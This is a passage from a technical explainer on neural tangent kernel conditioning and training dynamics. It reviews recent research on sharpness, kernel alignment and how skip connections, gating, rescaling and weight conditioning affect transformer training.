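At a perfect fit K = √((a² − b²)² + 4), so K falls as a² − b² shrinks towards zero. With η = 0.5, the stability limit on K is 4. If training starts at a = 2 and b = 0.45, where K is 4.2, the error changes sign at every step and grows from 0.10 to 0.27 over ten steps. By then the oscillation has reduced a² − b² enough for the error to start shrinking, and training ends at a perfect fit with K of about 3.7.

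Deep networks usually finish closer to the limit than this. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that well-understood models such as matrix factorisation often finish further from it. They construct a simple function that behaves like deep networks and prove that, for a large region of starting points, its final sharpness is close to 2/η.

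Cohen and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Kopitkov and Indelman in which the NTK's λmax rose to 2/η under the squared loss and stayed there. Under cross-entropy, the sharpness falls late in training because confident predictions flatten the loss, but the NTK's λmax continues to rise.

Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, so very wide networks can still follow the fixed-kernel theory. The precise level of 2/η applies only to full-batch training. With random batches, larger steps and smaller batches still lead to lower sharpness, but the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value.

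### What happens to the eigenvectors

Training can also change the directions that the kernel favours. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, followed the alignment between the kernel and the labels,

yᵀKy / (‖y‖² ‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The ratio is 1 if y is the only pattern with a non-zero eigenvalue.

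They trained a four-layer fully connected network and a small vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. They trained each network with several step sizes, starting from the same weights and stopping at roughly the same loss. Larger steps produced a final kernel with higher alignment, because its leading eigenvectors had moved towards the labels.

In one run of each network, they compared the periods in which the sharpness was falling with those in which it was rising. These are the average changes in alignment per step:

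| Network | Sharpness falling | Sharpness rising |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | +0.0029 to +0.0065 | −0.0014 to +0.0003 |
| Vision transformer | +0.00023 to +0.00067 | −0.00005 to −0.00004 |

Their model of a two-layer linear network suggests why. They assume that early training has reduced the first layer to a single direction. The output on the training set is then cv, for a number c and a vector v, and the kernel is c²XᵀX + vvᵀ, where the columns of X are the inputs. When the output fits the labels, v = y/c, so

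K = c²XᵀX + yyᵀ/c².

If the first term supplies the largest eigenvalue, reducing c lowers the sharpness and increases the labels' share of the kernel. Jiang and colleagues also found that adding a sharpness penalty to gradient flow raises the alignment, which supports a causal link between sharpness and alignment.

In their experiment with this linear network, the relative sizes of the eigenvalues hardly changed between step sizes, so the condition number would barely reflect the effect. It is less clear whether the alignment speeds up the rest of training, because by then the network has already fitted much of the labels and the remaining errors can point in other directions. The comparisons at equal loss do not measure whether later training is faster.

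### What remains of the eigenvalue account

The equation for the errors and the guarantee from λmin hold even when training isn't lazy, as long as we use the current empirical kernel at each moment. But we can't infer the speed of an ordinary training run from λmin at initialisation.

λmin remains the right quantity for arbitrary labels. The earlier comparisons of width, depth and skip connections by κ therefore compare guarantees on training speed. To predict which of two lazy networks will fit a particular dataset faster, we also need the components of the initial training error along the eigenvectors of each network's kernel.

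For networks that are not lazy, even the full initial spectrum is not enough to predict how fast they train. The initial λmax still gives a reasonable first guess at the step size, but the step size then influences how sharp the loss becomes and which patterns the kernel makes fastest to learn.

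## Can transformers be trained better by conditioning the kernel?

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a skip connection around every block. Their attention layers depend on the skip path more than ReLU layers do.

### Why attention needs the identity path

A transformer splits a text or image into T tokens, such as word fragments or image patches, and represents each as a list of d numbers. If the rows of a matrix X are the tokens, an attention layer computes

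attention(X) = P X W_V, with P = softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √k).

W_Q, W_K and W_V are the query, key and value weights, and k is the number of columns in W_Q. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so each token's output is a weighted average over all the tokens. A feedforward block, usually with one hidden layer, then processes each token separately.

Averaging makes tokens more alike. Suppose there are two tokens, each giving a weight of 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other, and W_V is the identity. The layer keeps the average of the two tokens and multiplies their difference by 0.2. If P is held fixed, 1 and 0.2 are also the singular values of the layer's input-output Jacobian, the derivative of its output with respect to its input. After ten such layers, the ratio between the two factors is 5¹⁰, almost 10 million. With skip connections, each layer multiplies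 the average by 2 and the difference by 1.2, so the ratio after ten layers is 165. A branch scale of 0.1 lowers it to 2.1. As in linear networks, the sign matters. If W_V is minus the identity and the branch scale is 1, the skip path and the attention branch cancel the average.

*Always Skip Attention* (Ji et al., 2025) argues that skip connections stabilise deep transformers by conditioning them in this way. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (Zhang and Martens, 2026) notes that this analysis assumes that the worst-conditioned block limits the conditioning of the whole network's Jacobian, and that attention blocks are much worse conditioned than feedforward ones. The first assumption leaves out how poor conditioning builds up with depth, as in the two-token example, where each layer has a condition number of only 5.

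### Two convergence theorems

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections*, proved convergence for a transformer with one attention head, one feedforward block and skip connections around both. They use the squared loss and leave out layer normalisation. Let H contain the feedforward block's hidden activations for every token in the training set, and let W_U be the matrix that produces the outputs. From a suitable initialisation, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηα, where

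α = σmin(W_U)² σmin(H)² / 16.

Apart from the 16, this is the smallest eigenvalue of the part of the NTK matrix that comes from the feedforward block's second weight matrix. It can be positive for arbitrary labels only if the block has at least as many hidden neurons as the training set has tokens. A thousand sequences of 100 tokens would need at least 100,000 hidden neurons.

Qin and colleagues bring in the skip connection by estimating α for Gaussian weights. The estimate depends on the smallest singular value of Z = X + attention(X), the input to the feedforward block. In the large-k limit they consider, P becomes a uniform average at initialisation. Without the skip connection, every token in a sequence then enters the feedforward block as the same vector, so Z has rank one and the estimate is zero. Adding X back restores the rank for almost any W_V.

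Without the skip path, the network could still correct errors that the tokens of a sequence share, though not errors that differ between them. Qin and colleagues' conclusion that the loss curve would stay flat is therefore too strong. The estimate also assumes at least four times as many outputs as embedding dimensions, and in that case some error patterns produce no gradient in the feedforward weights, with or without a skip path. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, one-layer transformers did train faster with skip connections.

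*Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) studies attention layers in the limit of infinitely many layers and heads. With a branch scale of 1/L, each layer moves the tokens only slightly, and the limit is a differential equation in which depth plays the role of time. The paper proves that gradient flow converges exponentially to a global minimum if the value weights' part of the NTK is positive at initialisation and the initial loss is small enough.

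They also worked out when this kernel is positive. Each training sequence defines a function of the query q, the logarithm of the average of e^(q·y) over the sequence's tokens y. The condition is that no linear combination of these functions is a constant plus a linear function, unless all its coefficients are zero. The derivative of each function is the weighted average of tokens that attention returns for q, so the attention outputs for different sequences have to vary with q in independent ways. Tokens drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy the condition with probability one.

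This plays the same role as the requirement that no two inputs be parallel in a two-layer ReLU network. It makes the kernel positive but doesn't give the size of its smallest eigenvalue, so it provides no useful estimate of training time. The theorem also can't be used to compare transformers with and without skip connections, because the differential equation exists only if each layer adds to its input.

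### From weight matrices to the kernel

Most attempts to condition transformers measure something other than the NTK. Some papers report the singular values of weight matrices, others those of a single layer's Jacobian with respect to its input or its own weights. (They define the condition number of a Jacobian J as a ratio of singular values, which is the square root of κ for JJᵀ.)

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a layer's weights combines the features entering the layer with the input-output Jacobians of all layers above it. Those Jacobians contain the weight matrices, so a weight matrix that nearly erases some direction also weakens the gradients that pass through it.

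But good conditioning in one of these matrices doesn't guarantee it in another. Two nearly identical training sequences make the NTK's λmin small however well conditioned the weights are, just as close inputs do in a ReLU network. Conversely, in deep critical ReLU networks, the NTK's conditioning improves with depth while the feature kernel's worsens. An experiment that improves the conditioning of the weights and speeds up training therefore supports the kernel explanation only if the NTK's conditioning also improved.

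### Gated linear units

Gated linear units come closest to a direct test. An ordinary feedforward block computes σ(Wx), while a gated one multiplies this, entry by entry, by a second linear map Gx. Many open language models now use such blocks. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, derived the NTK of a two-layer gated ReLU network and found that at large width

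K_gated ≈ K ∘ (XXᵀ/d),

where the rows of X are the training inputs and ∘ is the entrywise product.

The Schur bound from earlier shows that this product can't increase κ if the inputs have equal length. For two inputs 10 degrees apart, κ falls from 136 to 67 in the standard parameterisation at very large width. In the NTK scaling, with all layers trained, it falls only from 46 to 41.

With many inputs the effect can be much larger. The ordinary kernel has one huge eigenvalue because its entries are positive on average. For random inputs with mean zero, x·x′ averages to zero, so multiplying the kernel by it removes most of that eigenvalue. For 10,000 random points on the sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the power series for the kernel gives a κ above 5,000 without gating and below 10 with it. Lyu and colleagues state condition numbers of order N/d without gating and N/d² with it, but the eigenvalue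 estimates in their proof imply N and N/d. Gating improves κ by a factor of order d in either case. The improvement should be smaller for raw images, because their pixel values are never negative and so their inner products don't average to zero.

Lyu and colleagues also put gated blocks into a vision transformer and GPT-2, and measured a lower kernel condition number in both. In two-layer networks trained at the same learning rate, the ungated network's loss fell faster at first, but the gated network later overtook it. This crossing was less visible at higher learning rates. It fits the kernels' spectra, because the ungated kernel has the larger λmax and the gated one has the larger λmin.

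Their expected loss also contains the term tr[(I − ηK)²ᵗK], which comes from the random initial outputs. In this limit, the squared components of those outputs are on average proportional to the eigenvalues. That may be why Marreddy and Liu found the same proportionality in the training error vector.

### Rescaling a ReLU network

Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes the network's NTK but not the function it computes at initialisation. For example, the two-parameter network f(x) = abx gives the same outputs with (a, b) = (2, ½) as with (1, 1), but its kernel at x = 1 is 4.25 with the first setting and 2 with the second.

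Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, use this freedom once, before training starts. Their method considers every path through the network and the product of the weights along it. The NTK then factorises as

K(x, x′) = Z(x) Π Z(x′)ᵀ,

where Z depends on the input and on which neurons are active, and Π, the path kernel, depends only on the weights. The method chooses a scale for each neuron that brings Π as close as possible to a multiple of the identity, by a measure that needs only one number per parameter. The calculation takes at most about as long as one pass through the data.

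On CIFAR-10, fully connected networks with a few million parameters needed up to 1.5 times fewer passes to reach 99% training accuracy with rescaling than without it. The gain was largest with three hidden layers. A small convolutional network reached 80% test accuracy with rescaling, compared with 77% without it.

These results show that the starting parameterisation affects training even when the starting function is the same. They are weaker evidence about κ, because a well-conditioned Π does not separate two inputs with nearly the same Z. The criterion also ignores the overall size of Π, so rescaling can change the effective step size. The advantage faded at higher learning rates, as we would expect if part of it came from larger effective steps. All these experiments used stochastic gradient descent, and Lebeurrier and colleagues leave transformers and optimisers such as Adam to future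 work.

### Better-conditioned attention weights

*Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (Saratchandran and Lucey, 2026) changes only the starting weights of a transformer's attention layers. The query and key matrices start with perpendicular columns of length one, and the value matrix starts as a rectangular identity, so all three start with a condition number of 1. The method aims to improve the conditioning of the Jacobian of one attention layer with respect to its own weights.

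Their upper bound on this Jacobian's condition number contains the factor κ(W_V)(κ(W_Q) + κ(W_K)), which the new weights reduce to 2. This reduction is modest, because the factor is only 6.6 with Gaussian weights in a model of width 768, where each head typically has 768 by 64 weight matrices with condition numbers of about 1.8. The bound also contains the condition number of the softmax's derivative. This derivative is singular because attention weights always sum to 1, so the bound is infinite with either initialisation. If we leave out the zero singular value, the product rule used to derive the bound no longer holds in general.

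In two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, one of them ViT-B with about 86 million parameters, the attention Jacobian was better conditioned during training with the new initialisation than with the default. Across five vision transformers, the new initialisation raised accuracy by 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points. In the four for which Saratchandran and Lucey plot training time, it reached the default's final accuracy 20–30% sooner. It also raised a small BERT model's average score on a set of language tasks from 78.6 to 79.6.

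On small datasets, a scheme that imitates patterns in trained weights did about as well as conditioning. Both schemes raised the accuracy of a tiny vision transformer on a set of pet photographs from 26.7% to 47.7%, so the result doesn't show that conditioning itself caused the improvement.

### Conditioning weights throughout training

*PC Layer* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) keeps weight matrices well conditioned throughout training. The layer divides a weight matrix by its largest singular value, applies a polynomial that raises the small singular values, and then restores the original scale. The strongest version turns a singular value of 0.1 into 0.35 and leaves 1 unchanged, so the ratio between them falls from 10 to 2.8. After training, the transformed matrix replaces the original, so the finished model needs no extra compute to run.

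Wang and colleagues applied this to the feedforward blocks and the attention output matrices of Llama-style language models. They trained the 271-million-parameter model on 57 billion tokens and the 1-billion-parameter model on 160 billion. AdamW is a standard optimiser for language models, and Muon is a newer one that makes the singular values of each update nearly equal.

| Parameters | Optimiser | Reduction in final validation loss | Speed-up to the baseline's final loss |
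|---|---|---|---|
| 271 million | AdamW | 0.055 | 1.63 times |
| 1 billion | AdamW | 0.070 | 2 times |
| 271 million | Muon | 0.006 | 1.07 times |
| 1 billion | Muon | 0.012 | 1.13 times |

The learning rates were tuned for the baseline only, so the comparison doesn't favour the new method. In the 1-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, the largest singular value of the treated matrices ended at 7.7 times the average of the smallest tenth of singular values, compared with 17.3 times in the baseline.

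They did not measure the NTK, and their convergence theorem covers only deep linear networks whose weights stay well conditioned throughout training. The theorem's bound on the number of steps grows like the average layer's condition number to the power 2L, which is a factor of 7 × 10¹⁰ for L = 18 layers and a condition number of 2. The theorem supports the direction of the effect but can't account for a doubling in speed.

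### Are skip connections necessary?

Martens and co-authors showed in 2021 that very deep convolutional networks can train well without skip connections. Their method, deep kernel shaping, shifts and rescales the activation functions so that the initial network's feature kernel does not degenerate with depth. With K-FAC, an optimiser that approximates the curvature of the loss, these networks trained about as fast as standard residual networks.

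Softmax attention is harder to repair in this way because it always averages the tokens. Zhang and Martens replace the softmax attention matrix with the matrix exponential of S, where S is computed from the queries and keys and satisfies Sᵀ = −S. This exponential is always a rotation, so it mixes the tokens without shrinking the differences between them. They prove that stacking any number of these layers, with one head each and orthogonal value and output weights, preserves the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between tokens.

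They also proved that each layer's input-output Jacobian can have a condition number close to 1 at initialisation. To achieve this, they multiply S by a small number, which makes the attention matrix nearly the identity, so each token starts out attending almost only to itself. This network has no skip connection, but its initialisation has some of the same effect.

Zhang and Martens tested the design by training a vision transformer without skip connections or layer normalisation on MNIST. It matched the test performance of the standard transformer, trained almost as fast, and did better than a standard transformer without skip connections. So skip connections aren't necessary, at least on an easy task. The method doesn't apply to language models that predict one token at a time, because the rotation lets every token receive information from later ones.

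Other researchers keep the skip path but make it more flexible. Hyper-connections split it into several parallel streams and mix them at every block. To prevent explosions, a 2026 design restricts the mixing matrices to positive entries with rows and columns that sum to 1. Such a matrix averages the streams, so repeated mixing makes them alike, as attention does with tokens.

*JPmHC* (Sengupta, Wang and Brunswic, 2026) instead uses orthogonal mixing matrices, which preserve the differences between streams. It targets the singular values of the whole network's input-output Jacobian. By its analysis, even with orthogonal mixing, if the blocks are independent, the branches must still shrink like one over the square root of the number of mixing steps to keep the average squared singular value bounded.

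They compared the two kinds of mixing in a recursive transformer with 7 million parameters on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. As configured, each averaging step kept about 30% of the differences between streams, and the network applied 84 mixing steps in one round of training. Averaging would therefore shrink the differences to about 10⁻⁴⁴ of their original size. The orthogonal version scored four to seven percentage points higher than the averaging version on the three reported measures.

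That gap is hard to interpret because Sengupta and colleagues trained each version once, used the evaluation data to pick the best checkpoint for each measure, and used different gates in the two networks. On one measure, the gap nearly closed by the end of training. They also did not train a single-stream version, so we can't tell whether losing the extra streams is what hurt performance.

Orthogonal mixing did not improve a small language model in which the averaging matrices started close to the identity and the streams stayed distinct. The mean loss over three runs was 3.24 with orthogonal mixing and 3.23 without it. Sengupta and colleagues had expected no advantage in this case. They had also expected more stream collapse to mean a larger loss gap to an ordinary residual network, but this prediction failed.

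### Signal size, the optimiser and learned features

Most of these interventions change more than conditioning. At width 768, a Gaussian value matrix with the BERT baseline's standard deviation of 0.02 has singular values between about 0.4 and 0.7. The rectangular identity that replaces it has singular values of 1, which also makes the signals through the attention layer larger. Saratchandran and Lucey's main comparisons don't include Gaussian weights scaled up to the same size.

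Signal size matters for the polynomial method. When Wang and colleagues left out the step that restores each matrix's largest singular value, the 271-million-parameter model ended with a loss 0.045 higher than the baseline. With that step, but without the learnable scale they normally add, the loss was 0.048 lower than the baseline. Better-conditioned weights are therefore not enough on their own. Size may not be the whole explanation either, but the comparison doesn't settle this, because the polynomial raises most of the other singular values and so leaves each matrix larger overall. A baseline with weights enlarged by the same overall amount would separate the two effects.

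The polynomial also acts like a change of optimiser. Its slope is about 3.6 for very small singular values and close to zero for the largest, so the same change in the stored weights has a much bigger effect along weak directions than along strong ones. The gradients with respect to the stored weights contain the same slopes, so the NTK changes too, but through a redistribution of the step size rather than by making the network's function easier to fit.

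Most of the polynomial's benefit disappeared with Muon, which also redistributes the step size. In the 271-million-parameter model, switching from AdamW to Muon lowered the loss by 0.111, twice as much as adding the polynomial under AdamW. A plausible explanation is that both methods speed up slow learning along weak directions, so using one leaves little for the other to improve.

Learned features are less likely to explain why gated units help. Lyu and colleagues compared gated and ungated networks, including GPT-2 on web text, and found almost the same gap between training and test loss when training loss was equal. Gating thus seems to help mainly by letting networks fit the training data faster. Switching from stochastic gradient descent to AdamW changed the gap far more than gating did.

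Training seems to undo good conditioning in large language models. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact input-output Jacobians for three trained models. In Llama 3.1 8B, single layers had condition numbers of around a million near the start of the network and 100 to 1,000 in the middle. They also multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers and estimated that a small change at the input can effectively reach the end of the network along only about seven of 4,096 directions.

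Most of this bottleneck comes from training. In OLMo 3 7B, which had checkpoints available from different stages, the effective number of directions fell from about 326 at initialisation to about 42 at the end of pretraining. So a model can train successfully while its input-output Jacobian becomes much worse conditioned, perhaps because the model learns to ignore differences that don't affect its predictions. These Jacobians describe how one text's representation responds to small changes, so they do not determine λmin of the NTK matrix over the whole training set.
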